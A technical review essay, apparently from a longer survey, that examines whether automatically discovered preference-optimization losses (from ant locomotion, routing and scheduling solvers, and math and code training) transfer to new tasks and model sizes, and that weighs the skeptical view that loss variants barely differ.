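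The loss that evolved at 30% noise with a free g transferred well, with a higher average than any established method on all four datasets. On clean data it matched the target agent. Its 127-point lead over SimPO on mixed-quality data is within random variation, but at 10% noise it beat IPO, the best established method there, by 672 points. It also did slightly better at 10% noise than the free-g loss that had evolved at that noise level, which scored 3724. A harder dataset may select for a more robust loss, but with only one reported search per dataset, the result could also be luck. Searching over several datasets at once would be a more direct way to get robustness.

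Much of the improvement didn't need an unusual formula. With g fixed, the one-step searches always ended at a version of CPO with different weights on its terms. The version from the 10% data beat ordinary CPO by 339 points on clean data and by 846 on the dataset it was discovered on. Its score at 30% noise is less certain, because the paper reports almost exactly the same score and error at 20%. The two-step searches with g fixed returned DPO. They could have replaced the KL divergence but found nothing better, which is good evidence for the original derivation, at least on this robot.

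All of these transfers used the same robot and task. Alfano and colleagues also ran five established methods on Hopper, a one-legged robot that had to learn from scratch, and the ranking changed. With 10% of labels flipped, DPO scored higher than SimPO on the ant (3082 to 2314), but SimPO scored higher on Hopper (1794 to 693). The published paper gives no Hopper scores for the discovered losses, so it's unclear whether they would still perform well on a second robot, let alone on language tasks.

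Earlier work gave some reason to expect transfer. In *Learning Mirror Maps in Policy Mirror Descent* (Alfano, Towers and colleagues, 2024), an overlapping group evolved the function h for ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent collects its own experience, and it also worked well in other environments. But those environments were simple games and grid worlds, and such an agent can correct for a poor update, which training on a fixed set of pairs doesn't allow.

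### The shape that evolution preferred

The free-g losses are the interesting ones. Write d for the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, without a reference model. For the mixed-quality data, Alfano and colleagues give this simplified form of what the search found, a quantity to maximize:

0.82 · log π(chosen) + 1.7d + 0.33d² + 0.36d³

The preference part has a slope of 1.7 at d = 0 and 7.3 at d = 2. The better the policy already ranks a pair, the harder this loss pushes the answers apart. DPO, SimPO and ORPO instead make their largest updates on pairs the policy ranks wrongly.

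For 30% noise, the paper prints the preference part as max(1.39d², 0.12d). As printed, this would push a wrongly ranked pair further in the wrong direction, because d² grows as d becomes more negative. The search allowed only increasing functions, so the formula must be missing something, most likely a condition that sets the square to zero when d is negative. With that condition, it fits the researchers' description, in which the loss ignores the preference in a wrongly ranked pair and only trains the policy to imitate the chosen answer. This is sensible when three labels in ten are wrong, because a label that strongly conflicts with the policy's ranking may well be one of them. Anyone who copied the printed formula would get a different and much worse loss.

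The researchers inferred from these curves the principle that a loss should keep optimizing a pair after the policy ranks it correctly. Two hand-designed losses supported this. RRHF, an older method, drops its preference term as soon as the chosen answer is more probable, while SLiC-HF continues up to a margin, and SLiC-HF did better on all four datasets. The researchers then removed the limit altogether to create Linear Preference Optimization, which optimizes every pair equally strongly, whatever the gap between its two answers. It scored 3774 on clean data and 3617 at 10% noise, above every established method, but only 2841 on mixed-quality data and 1569 at 30% noise, where plain supervised fine-tuning reached 2049. So even on the ant, the principle alone recovered only part of the best discovered loss's performance.

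### On language models

Alfano and colleagues then trained language models with the discovered losses. The losses with a fixed g performed about as well as CPO, which is unsurprising because they were CPO with different constants. The losses with a free g "performed poorly". The paper gives no scores for either group and doesn't mention any attempt to retune the constants.

The first version of the paper, *Learning Loss Landscapes in Preference Optimization* (2024), was more optimistic, reporting that the discovered losses carried over to a language model and outperformed ORPO on mixed-quality data. Both reports may be right. In all three language-model comparisons in the published results, CPO's win rate is 1.0 to 3.0 points higher than ORPO's, and DPO's is higher than both. A discovered loss that behaved like CPO could therefore beat ORPO and still offer nothing new.

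One of the researchers' two explanations for the failure of the free-g losses is that they overfitted to a task with dense data. The ant dataset holds about 2.5 million steps of walking, all from two agents, so it covers most of the situations a three-legged ant gets into, but seven thousand pairs of answers cover almost none of what a language model might write. An aggressive loss can then keep widening the gap on the training pairs while the model gets worse at everything the pairs don't cover.

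The other explanation is that the losses only received log-probabilities between about −14 and −8 during the search, and their shape is less regular outside that range. A language model's log-probabilities will almost certainly fall outside it. For example, a 200-token answer with an average log-probability of −1 per token has a total of −200, so it is outside the range whether one sums or averages. The simplified formula for mixed-quality data describes the real function only within the range, but it suggests what could happen beyond it. Its slope is about 13 at d = 3 and about 2,700 at d = 50, so a few pairs with large gaps could dominate every update.

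If the range was the problem, the shape may be fine, and rescaling the inputs could fix the failure. Rescaling would not help if the shape worked only because the data were dense. The paper doesn't report a run that would distinguish these explanations, so the failure is evidence against transferring the loss unchanged, but it doesn't show whether the loss would transfer after retuning.

Another option, between reusing a learned function and starting again from an idea, is to write a short formula that imitates the function. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) calls this symbolic distillation and examines whether it helps a learned algorithm generalize. In an earlier reinforcement learning example from 2022, Chris Lu and others distilled a learned network by hand into a formula called Discovered Policy Optimisation. Alfano and colleagues had such formulas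 for their ant losses, but they report no language-model results for them and designed a new loss instead.

### TA-MPO

The new loss is called temporally aware MPO, or TA-MPO. It maximizes

(1 − α(t)) · log π(chosen) + α(t) · log σ(β(log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)) − γ)

where t runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. The left-hand term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. The other is SimPO's preference term, although the formula as printed omits SimPO's division by length. The weight α moves training from imitation to preference, and the researchers tried three schedules for it.

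| Schedule | α(t) | α halfway | α at 90% of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (steady) | t | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 (delayed) | t² | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 3 (late switch) | σ(20(t − 0.75)) | 0.007 | 0.95 |

They trained Gemma 7B on two preference datasets, the DPO Mix 7K that Lu and colleagues had used and the similarly sized Capybara. They trained Mistral 7B on DPO Mix 7K, and used Llama 3.1 70B to compare each model's AlpacaEval answers with GPT-4's. The table gives win rates in percent, with length-controlled win rates in parentheses. The standard errors are about 1.6 points for the plain rates and 0.3 or less for the length-controlled ones.

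| | Gemma 7B, DPO Mix | Gemma 7B, Capybara | Mistral 7B, DPO Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 28.9 (21.9) | 29.2 (25.3) | 31.0 (21.7) |
| ORPO | 27.4 (21.5) | 28.2 (24.2) | 28.0 (21.1) |
| DPO | 30.7 (31.0) | 37.9 (32.8) | 32.8 (29.5) |
| SimPO | 32.5 (25.8) | 27.3 (23.6) | 28.1 (22.6) |
| TA-MPO, schedule 1 | 31.5 (25.0) | 34.2 (30.0) | 39.6 (30.4) |
| TA-MPO, schedule 2 | 27.8 (23.2) | 33.4 (29.6) | 36.6 (27.7) |
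| TA-MPO, schedule 3 | 35.4 (29.1) | 39.4 (33.8) | 41.6 (30.6) |

With the late switch, TA-MPO had the highest plain win rate in every column. Length control removes most of that lead, although according to the abstract TA-MPO significantly outperforms existing baselines. On Mistral 7B, its 8.8-point advantage over DPO shrinks to 1.1, so most of it probably came from longer answers. On Capybara the length-controlled advantage is 1.0 point, and on Gemma 7B with DPO Mix, DPO wins by 1.9. Unlike the ant results, these have standard errors that leave out seed noise, which could easily account for one or two points.

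### Did the principle transfer?

The schedules allow a direct test because the researchers also ran all three on the ant. Schedule 2 was best on all four ant datasets, and the late switch was worst, falling below plain supervised fine-tuning on three of them. On language models the order was exactly reversed in every column, with or without length control. Anyone choosing a schedule from the ant results would have picked schedule 2, which loses to DPO on all three length-controlled comparisons. The general idea of moving from imitation to preference may have transferred, but the best schedule for doing so did not. The reported success is also that of the best of three schedules on the final benchmark, while DPO had a single setting of β.

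It's also unclear how much of TA-MPO came from the search. The search repeatedly produced the imitation term, but CPO and ORPO already had one. The preference term is SimPO's, which the researchers chose partly because SimPO had scored well on the clean and mixed-quality ant data. Training schedules were familiar from earlier work on reinforcement learning. TA-MPO also lacks the distinctive feature of the free-g losses, whose updates grow as the gap widens. SimPO's updates shrink as the gap widens, and a margin only delays this. The strong form of the principle that evolution found, in which updates grow with the gap, failed on language models. The weak form, in which updates never stop completely, succeeded, but DPO already satisfied it.

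The training settings also differed. The one-step methods, including TA-MPO, had four epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. DPO and SimPO had three epochs of supervised fine-tuning at that rate, then one epoch of preference training at 5 × 10⁻⁷. The late switch reaches its midpoint at t = 0.75, the end of the third epoch. TA-MPO with this schedule is therefore very close to the SimPO baseline, with three epochs of imitation followed by one of preference training, except that its nominal learning rate in the final epoch is 100 times higher. *SimPO* reports that the best learning rate differs between methods and strongly affects benchmark scores. The researchers also trained with LoRA, which updates small added matrices instead of the full weights and usually needs a higher learning rate, so one epoch at 5 × 10⁻⁷ may have trained the baselines too little.

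The shared β of 0.05 is a problem for SimPO in particular. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) found that 0.05 gave DPO the best compromise between stability and performance, but it recommends 1.0 to 1.5 for SimPO, and *SimPO* searched between 2.0 and 2.5. Papers disagree on how much this matters. *A Practical Analysis* describes SimPO as robust to its hyperparameters, while *ξ-DPO* (2026) finds it highly sensitive to β, because β also determines how strongly the loss down-weights pairs that the policy already separates well. Neither view makes 0.05 a natural choice for SimPO, though TA-MPO used the same value and still did well.

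The low β also undermines one of the experiments that Alfano and colleagues offer in support of their principle. They raised SimPO's margin γ from 0 to 10, expecting that larger updates on correctly ranked pairs would help. But at β = 0.05, SimPO already weights those pairs almost as heavily as wrongly ranked ones. If the two answers' average log-probabilities per token differ by 0.5, a correctly ranked pair gets 98% of the weight of a wrongly ranked one, compared with 37% at β = 2. Raising γ then mostly scales all the updates together, and Adam, the usual optimizer, largely cancels a common factor. Consistent with this, the win rate on Capybara stayed between 27.0% and 28.0%, and on DPO Mix it rose from 30.5% to 33.6%, a rise of less than two standard errors.

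Adding an imitation term to SimPO showed the opposite pattern. At γ = 1, the term raised the win rate on Capybara from 27.5% to 35.1% but made no difference on DPO Mix. The researchers conclude that all their insights from the ant transfer to language models, but each of these two insights has support from only one dataset.

The best evidence for the principle is the comparison between TA-MPO and CPO, since both losses combine imitation with a preference term, need no reference model, and had the same learning rate and number of epochs. With the late switch, TA-MPO leads CPO by 7.2 to 8.9 points after length control. That gap is far too large to come from the choice of test prompts, and a higher learning rate can't explain it. The schedule therefore seems to matter a great deal, but it puts imitation first and preference training last, as developers already did when they fine-tuned a model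 and then ran DPO. A SimPO run with the higher learning rate in its final epoch would show whether blending the two stages adds anything, though the paper doesn't include one.

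## Searching separately for each task or once across many

The losses that evolved on the ant may have failed on language models because they came from a single, unusual search setting. One way to avoid this is to run a new search for each task, so that no loss has to transfer. The alternative is to score every candidate on many tasks, so that the search favors losses that work across tasks.

The best evidence for searching separately for each task comes from work on preference losses, but for programs that plan routes and schedules rather than language models. Nearly all the evidence for searching once across many tasks comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards instead of preference pairs, so it applies to preference losses only by analogy.

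### Preference losses for routes and schedules

*AutoPref* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched for a separate preference loss for each of four optimization problems. The traveling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every city. In vehicle routing, vehicles with limited capacity serve customers from a depot. The other two, the flexible flow shop and the job shop, are factory scheduling problems in which the last job should finish as early as possible.

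A neural solver builds a tour one city at a time, much as a language model builds an answer one token at a time, and the tour's log-probability is a sum over these steps. During training, the solver samples several tours for the same problem and a program computes their lengths. Any two tours of different lengths form a preference pair, with the shorter one as the chosen answer. This setting is easier than a fixed dataset of human or AI judgments because the labels are never wrong and new pairs keep coming from the current policy.

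Write Δp for the log-probability of the chosen solution minus that of the rejected one, without a reference model. The simplest hand-designed loss, which comes from *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025), is

−log σ(αΔp)

This is DPO without the reference model and with α in place of β. A second hand-designed loss, BOPO, averages the log-probabilities over steps, as SimPO does over tokens, and multiplies their difference by the ratio of the two costs.

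AutoPref uses a language model to write a loss as two programs. The *pairwise loss*, f, takes only information about the two solutions in a pair, including their costs, their log-probabilities and their ranks among the sampled solutions. The *weighting program*, g, also uses the rest of the sampled set and sets the pair's weight. Training minimizes the weighted average Σgf / Σg over all pairs. The search first looks for f with equal weights, then fixes f and looks for g. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, since the best f under equal weights may not be the best one to combine with any g.

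### Checks before training

Before a candidate is trained, it has to pass four groups of checks. The first is the usual test that the code runs quickly enough and returns finite numbers. Another rejects weighting programs that give nearly equal weights, because the search has already tried equal weights.

A third check requires the gradients for the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers to change sign when the two answers are swapped. DiscoPOP would probably fail this check, so a search that included it would have discarded the loss before training any model. For a pair with ρ = 2, DiscoPOP's update raises the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Swapping the labels makes ρ = −2, which is inside the interval where DiscoPOP's slope has the wrong sign, so the update still favors the same answer, which is now the rejected one.

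The remaining check matters most for transfer. It multiplies all costs by a positive number a, adds a constant b, and rejects the candidate if the loss changes by more than a small tolerance ε:

|L(a·o₁ + b, a·o₂ + b) − L(o₁, o₂)| ≤ ε

Costs grow with the size of the problem. The best tours average 7.8 in length for 100 cities and 23.1 for 1,000, so a constant that suits the cost differences at one size may be badly wrong at another. A fixed β has the same weakness when ρ covers a wider range on new data. The check is meant to remove this weakness in advance, whereas the quick tests in the DiscoPOP search only caught invalid code.

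Taken literally, though, the check is too strict. With a suitable a and b, one can turn any two unequal costs into any other two in the same order. A pairwise loss that passed exactly could therefore use only the order of the costs and not the size of the gap. Yet the loss that AutoPref found for tours does use the gap:

f = −log σ(clip[αΔp(1 − kq)]), with q = Δo / (1 + Δo)

Δo is the difference in cost, k is a constant between 0 and 1, and "clip" limits the value to a fixed range. If Δo rises from 0.1 to 1, q rises from 0.09 to 0.5. Presumably the loss passed because the program rescales costs before f receives them, or because the tolerance is loose. The main text doesn't specify which, and it matters to anyone reusing the formula on costs in other units.

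The weighting program for tours handles scale better. It multiplies two ratios and clips the result:

g = clip[(Δo / m) · (|Δp| / s)]

where m is the median absolute deviation of the costs in the sampled set and s is the standard deviation of the log-probabilities. If every cost or every log-probability doubles, the ratios stay the same. In effect, the formula retunes part of itself for each problem. The same trick is available for language models, where a loss could divide ρ by its spread within the batch, but it's no guarantee of transfer. DBAQL, the loss with the best score in the DiscoPOP search, also depended on that spread and did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval.

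### Transfer to larger problems

Each search used one problem size and short training runs, some starting from a fresh solver and others from a partly trained one. Gu and colleagues then froze the winning loss and used it to fully train new solvers at that size and two others. They measured the *optimality gap*, which is how much worse the solver's solutions are than those of a strong conventional program.

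| Problem and size | Best hand-designed preference loss | AutoPref, equal weights | AutoPref, both programs | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tour, 50 cities | 0.139% | 0.030% | 0.019% | 0.120 |
| Tour, 100 (search) | 0.174% | 0.125% | 0.088% | 0.086 |
| Tour, 1,000 | 10.644% | 9.708% | 9.395% | 1.249 |
| Vehicle routing, 50 customers | 1.201% | 0.814% | 0.686% | 0.515 |
| Vehicle routing, 100 (search) | 1.449% | 1.086% | 1.022% | 0.427 |
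| Vehicle routing, 1,000 | 6.968% | 3.763% | 3.407% | 3.561 |
| Flow shop, 50 jobs | 0.637% | 0.587% | 0.526% | 0.111 |
| Flow shop, 100 (search) | −1.395% | −1.673% | −1.716% | 0.321 |
| Flow shop, 1,000 | 0.098% | 0.098% | 0.071% | 0.027 |
| Job shop, 10 × 10 | 4.077% | 3.521% | 3.048% | 1.029 |
| Job shop, 15 × 15 (search) | 8.108% | 8.300% | 7.629% | 0.479 |
| Job shop, 50 × 20 | 7.700% | 7.670% | 7.641% | 0.059 |

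A negative gap means that the neural solver found better schedules than the conventional program did. The advantage is in percentage points.

The discovered losses kept an advantage at all eight sizes outside the search, a better record of frozen transfer than DiscoPOP's. On routing, the advantage was much larger with 1,000 cities or customers than with 100, and most of it came from the pairwise loss alone. On scheduling, it nearly disappeared at the largest sizes. The 0.027-point advantage on the large flow shop is 0.22 time units in a schedule of about 804, averaged over 100 test problems. Gu and colleagues describe the scheduling results as exceptionally resilient, but they don't report how much results vary between training runs, and differences this small could be noise.

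The vehicle routing result is far too large to dismiss in that way. It looks a little less impressive beside POMO, an ordinary reinforcement learning method whose gap of 6.623% was already smaller than that of either hand-designed preference loss. Another caveat is that α controls how much the solver explores during training in *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, so its best value may well change between 100 customers and 1,000. Gu and colleagues gave all methods the same architecture and training budget within each family of problems, but they don't say in the main text whether they tuned α at each size.

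These results concern problem size, not model size. A solver for 1,000 cities takes ten times as many steps as one for 100, but the network is no larger. The closest equivalent for a language model would be a loss found on short answers and then used on answers ten times as long. Testing this would be useful because length changes the range of ρ, but it wouldn't show whether a loss found with 7 billion parameters would keep its advantage with 70 billion.

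### Are separate losses necessary?

Gu and colleagues conclude from their results that losses need to be task-specific. Their argument is partly sound, because the ranking of the two hand-designed losses reverses between problems. On 100-city tours, the simpler loss has a gap of 0.174% and BOPO has a gap of 1.148%, while on the 15 × 15 job shop the gaps are 36.841% and 8.108%. The simpler loss's designers had tested it on tours, vehicle routing and the flow shop, so it is a clear example of a loss that works on several tasks but fails on another.

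But this doesn't show that each task needs its own discovered loss. Testing that would require training a job-shop solver with the loss discovered for tours, and so on for the other combinations. The main text reports no such test and doesn't point to one in the appendices. Four losses and four problems make 16 combinations, and the published results cover the four in which the loss and the problem match. If the tour loss did almost as well on the job shop as the job-shop loss does, one search would have been enough. The experiments show that searching beats two particular hand-designed losses, which could be true whether or not each task needs its own search.

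### Separate searches for math and code

The nearest thing to a task-by-task search on language models is *Beyond KL Divergence* (Yuan, Khandoga and Sankarapu, 2026), which searched separately on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters writes eight answers to each question, and training uses rewards from an automatic check rather than preferences. It favors answers with above-average rewards, while a penalty keeps the model being trained close to the reference model.

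The penalty is normally based on the KL divergence. Yuan and colleagues allowed any Bregman divergence, the same generalization as in Mirror Preference Optimization, and defined the divergence with a neural network of 380 parameters. An evolution strategy tried 12 versions of the network in each of 15 rounds, or 180 training runs per search. These runs lasted 200 steps for math and 100 for code, compared with 4,000 and 1,000 in the final runs.

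The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over three training runs. Dr. GRPO and GSPO are two versions of the underlying training method.

| Penalty | Math, Dr. GRPO | Code, Dr. GRPO | Math, GSPO | Code, GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 81.2 ± 0.7 | 59.8 ± 0.5 | 80.7 ± 0.9 | 57.6 ± 0.7 |
| Squared distance (hand-designed) | 86.7 ± 0.4 | 60.2 ± 0.3 | 83.6 ± 0.8 | 58.3 ± 0.4 |
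| Random network | 85.1 ± 0.5 | 60.1 ± 0.6 | 85.3 ± 0.6 | 57.9 ± 0.5 |
| Evolved network | 85.5 ± 0.4 | 60.8 ± 0.2 | 85.6 ± 0.5 | 58.0 ± 0.4 |

The evolved penalty beat the squared distance, a one-line formula, in two of the four comparisons and lost in the other two. A network with random weights did almost as well as an evolved one, which is stronger evidence against the value of the search. Evolution added between 0.1 and 0.7 points, and the 0.6-point gain on the code test amounts to three problems out of 500. Yuan and colleagues say random networks are good enough for most purposes, although they also found that evolution reduced the variation between runs on code.

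Surprisingly, a random penalty beat KL by about four points on math. A likely explanation is that the random penalty was very weak. The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.01, while the network penalties had one of 0.0001, and the networks' own weights also started out very small. The policy may have benefited from being less constrained. A run with no penalty would settle this, but the published results don't include one.

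Nobody has tried the evolved penalties outside their search tasks. Yuan and colleagues did test the models trained on MBPP on another set of programming problems, HumanEval, where models trained with the evolved penalty scored 60.7% and those trained with KL or the squared distance scored 62.1%. This measures how well the trained models generalize, much as AlpacaEval did for DiscoPOP. Testing whether the penalty itself transfers would require training a new model on the second task with the penalty from the first, which Yuan and colleagues leave to future work.

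Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, ran a more ambitious search within one task. Their system, POISE, started from GRPO, a standard method for training language models on rewards, and used Gemini 3 Pro to propose changes to it. It evaluated 64 algorithms, including GRPO, on a math model with 1.5 billion parameters. The best one raised a weighted average over six math benchmarks from 47.8 to 52.5. The search used this same average to select algorithms, although Xia and colleagues call the evaluation held-out. The 2025 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, accounts for 3.3 points of the 4.6-point gain. The model solved 13 of those problems at least once in 32 attempts, up from 8 with GRPO.

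The paper states in its limitations section that whether the discoveries transfer to dialogue, code generation and tool use "remains to be established", and it also calls for tests at other scales. There is also reason for caution about transferring the ideas instead of the algorithms, because one of the main discoveries, "analytic-variance scaling", adds almost nothing to GRPO. It divides each reward's distance from the group average by √(mean of squares − square of mean), which is another way to write the standard deviation that GRPO already uses. The two printed formulas differ only in how they avoid division by zero, so the variant's 3.1-point gain must have come from something else, such as its stricter rules on answer format, or from chance.

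### Searching across many environments

Reinforcement learning researchers have run searches across many tasks for years. Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, which describes work accepted at a 2021 conference, reports that losses evolved over a set of simple environments also worked in more complex ones. The largest project of this kind is DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025.

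*disco rl*, the project page of Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), describes a neural network that computes the loss for a population of agents, each in its own environment. The system measures how well the agents perform and adjusts the network so that agents trained with it do better. The first version of the learned rule, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games. The researchers then kept this rule fixed and used it to train new agents in ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of environments that were not part of the search. Next they added both collections to the search, which produced Disco103, and tested the two versions in Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were in neither search.

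Oh and colleagues report that the rule became stronger as they increased the number, variety and complexity of the environments. It also worked for agents with many more parameters than those in the search. These results are the best evidence for the broad view, and on model size they go further than any evidence available for preference losses. They don't isolate the effect of variety, because the amount of experience also grew, and that might improve a rule even without new kinds of environment. The agents also collect new experience as they learn, unlike a language model that trains on a fixed set of pairs.

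The search method can affect generalization too, not just the breadth of the search. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* compares several methods, including evolving a neural network and having a language model write code using a procedure based on DiscoPOP's. The component closest to a preference loss is a function with a handful of inputs that discourages large updates. The researchers searched for this function on either an ordinary simulated ant or a set of small arcade games, then used it to train agents in other environments. The language model's functions performed worst in the environments used for the search but best in the others.

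The researchers' explanation is that the language model stayed close to its starting point, PPO, a hand-designed algorithm that already works in many environments. Similarly, a discovered loss that is nearly DPO will work almost anywhere DPO works, but will probably have little advantage over it. DiscoPOP's results on Reddit summaries, where it roughly matched DPO, seem to fit this pattern.

The comparison doesn't favor language models for every component. For one with about 20 inputs, the language model's proposals failed badly and only the evolved networks worked well. Preference losses of the form f(βρ) have a single input per pair, so the advice to use a language model should apply to them. But that advice assumes that one can tune hyperparameters in the target setting, so it covers only transfer with retuning. The study also ran only one search per method. It concludes that replacing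 an evolved network with a short formula, known as symbolic distillation, is unlikely to improve performance, so this probably won't fix the ant losses.

DiscoRL's rule generalizes well even though it is a large neural network, perhaps because it was discovered across many environments. The network had to work on 57 games, so it couldn't fit the peculiarities of one the way a network evolved on a single robot can. If that explanation is right, a narrow search should keep to short formulas close to a known loss, and only a broad search should use a flexible function. This is plausible, but the projects differ in so many other ways that it remains a guess.

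### Keeping the test tasks hidden

A search across many tasks still needs to be tested on tasks it hasn't used. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoGen, a system that generates research tasks for language-model agents, such as inventing a loss for image classification. The agent can run experiments on some datasets, and DiscoGen scores the finished algorithm on others that the agent never sees. DiscoGen can generate about 100 billion tasks across 14 areas of machine learning, but preference learning isn't one of them.

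Goldie and colleagues tested three open models from 2025 on a fixed selection of tasks and converted the results to Elo ratings, as used in chess. The human-designed baseline was rated 1129 on the datasets available during discovery and 1144 on the hidden datasets, while the best agent, running DeepSeek-V3.2, fell from 1031 to 998. The baseline's expected win rate against that agent therefore rose from about 64% to about 70%. This suggests modest overfitting to the discovery datasets, although one of the three agents moved in the opposite direction. Agents built on current models would also fail less often than these.

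In a second experiment, another language model revised the agent's instructions 30 times, using results from 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. The table shows the agent's Elo ratings afterwards, with 95% intervals of roughly ±23 to ±29.

| Tasks used for revision | Discovery datasets | Hidden datasets | Hidden datasets in new areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 994 |
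| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1024 |

On hidden datasets, more tasks always gave a better agent, although in new areas the intervals for 1 and 30 tasks overlap. The discovery datasets showed no such trend. Choosing by those scores alone would have favored the instructions from five tasks, which came third of four on the hidden datasets. This suggests that, for preference losses too, scores from the search setting can be a poor guide even to which of several searches went best. But the experiment improved the agent that does the searching, so it doesn't show that a loss selected on 30 tasks transfers better than a loss selected on one.

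DiscoGen also partly supports the opposite view. Goldie and colleagues found that the ranking of discovered algorithms often changed between datasets within the same task. If the best algorithm differs even between two image datasets, a single loss for everything will fall short of the best performance on each.

### What a direct comparison would involve

None of these projects compares one search for preference losses across many tasks with separate searches for each task, though the comparison wouldn't need an unusual amount of compute. The DiscoPOP search took about 400 GPU-hours. Scoring the same number of candidates on four tasks with similar compute needs would take about 1,600 GPU-hours, the same as four separate searches. A separate search for a fifth task would take another 400 GPU-hours, while the loss selected across the first four would need no further search if it transfers.

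Suppose, with invented numbers, that loss A beats tuned DPO by 4 points on dialogue but trails it by 2 on summarization, while loss B beats it by 1.5 on both. A search on dialogue alone selects A, and a search on both tasks selects B. Someone who only wants a chatbot should prefer A. For an unknown task, B is the better choice, but two tasks are a small sample and B could still fail on a third.

Something like this may have happened with DiscoPOP. PADLL, which came out of the same search, beat it on six of the eight AlpacaEval and summarization measures, so a search that scored both tasks might well have selected PADLL. The margins are mostly small, though, and PADLL did much worse than DiscoPOP on one of the summarization measures. Searching in one demanding setting may also give some of the benefit of searching across many, since the most robust loss on the ant evolved on the noisiest labels.

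A search across many tasks also has to put their scores on a common scale. AutoPref scores a candidate loss by how much it lowers the objective value relative to a hand-designed loss. A 1% improvement is about 0.08 on a 100-city tour and about 12 on a 15 × 15 job shop. An average of these raw numbers would depend almost entirely on the job shop, so the search would again be narrow. Averaging percentage gaps or using rankings like those in DiscoGen would help, but rankings ignore how large an improvement is.

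One compromise is to reuse the search strategy but not the loss. *Dream-COP* (2026) tests this for programs that solve optimization problems. Its system learns a policy for deciding what to try next, and the researchers moved that policy, with its code unchanged, from tours to bin packing, from bin packing to flow-shop scheduling, and from scheduling to tours. In all three cases, the transferred policy led to better solutions than a fixed search policy, with 25% to 64% fewer search steps. On bin packing, it also beat a policy learned on bin packing itself, with a gap of 1.06% against 1.20%. If the same held for preference losses, each new task would still need its own search, but a shorter one.

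## The view that loss variants barely differ and their ranking depends on model size

Searching for preference losses is worth the compute only if some losses are meaningfully better than others, which skeptics doubt. If losses perform similarly when researchers tune them the same way, a search has little to find, and the winning loss has little advantage to lose in a new setting. Skeptics also argue that rankings change with model size, so the best loss on a small model may be the worst on a large one. The two claims are in tension, since losses that perform alike have no ranking to change, but the evidence is stronger for the first.

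### Twenty variants on grade-school math

Li makes the skeptical case most plainly. To compare DPO with 19 variants, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on pairs of its own answers to the GSM8K training problems and measured how many of the 1,319 test problems it then solved. The table shows ten of the 20 losses, with averages and standard deviations over five runs. DPOP discourages any fall in the chosen answer's probability, BetaDPO adjusts β during training, and AlphaPO generalizes SimPO.

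| Loss | Accuracy (%) | Difference from DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 ± 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.0134 |
| DPOP | 53.62 ± 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.0189 |
| IPO | 52.36 ± 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.0614 |
| CPO | 51.43 ± 1.57 | +1.67 | 0.2187 |
| KTO | 50.48 ± 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.6211 |
| Hinge | 49.87 ± 2.43 | +0.11 | 0.9449 |
| DPO | 49.76 ± 2.27 | | |
| BetaDPO | 45.75 ± 4.31 | −4.02 | 0.1145 |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 ± 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.0204 |
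| SimPO | 38.23 ± 2.12 | −11.54 | < 0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons, about one would fall below the usual threshold of p = 0.05 by chance. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, dividing the threshold by 19 to get 0.0026. No variant beat DPO by that standard, though ORPO came closest. The only significant difference was that SimPO did worse than DPO.

Li concludes that the choice of loss makes a difference of about 1 percentage point, compared with about 50 for model size, 10 for the training paradigm (imitation, preference training or reinforcement learning) and 9 for whether the model learns from fresh answers or a fixed set. Li draws a parallel with generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, where a controlled comparison in 2018 found that most published variants did no better than the original.

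The 1-point figure is hard to reconcile with a table in which losses range from 11.5 points below DPO to 4.1 above it. The table does support the claim that a loss can easily be much worse than DPO but not clearly better. The DiscoPOP search showed the same pattern on MT-Bench, where some proposed losses scored far below DPO and the best scored only slightly above it.

A nonsignificant difference doesn't show that two losses perform equally, though. Li states that five runs per loss are enough to detect a 1-point difference with 80% probability, but that can't be right if ORPO's 4-point lead wasn't significant. Li could easily have missed an advantage the size of DiscoPOP's on AlpacaEval, which was at most 2 points over DPO.

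The reported variation between runs is in doubt. Li discovered late that the training program had not passed the random seed to the component that shuffles the data, so runs with different seeds used the pairs in the same order. For 12 of the 20 variants, the final loss was identical in all five runs. In these tests the model always output its most probable next token, so identical training should have produced identical scores. Yet every variant in the table has a standard deviation of at least 0.60. Perhaps Li fixed the fault and updated the table but not the text.

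After the fix, Li trained DPO again with three seeds and got 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%, which are much closer together than a standard deviation of 2.27 suggests. Against those three runs, ORPO would lead by 4.8 points, with p about 0.001, below the corrected threshold. So the main finding, that none of the variants beat DPO, depends on which set of DPO runs one uses.

Li worked alone, and a second reader might have caught that the paper and its code describe two of the losses differently. In the paper, ODPO is online DPO and RDPO is a robust divergence penalty. In oxRL, the software Li wrote for the study, ODPO is "Offset DPO" and R-DPO penalizes length. Li has released the code, settings and raw outputs, so anyone can check which version ran.

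DiscoPOP is among the 51 algorithms that oxRL implements, but neither it nor any other discovered loss appears in the results.

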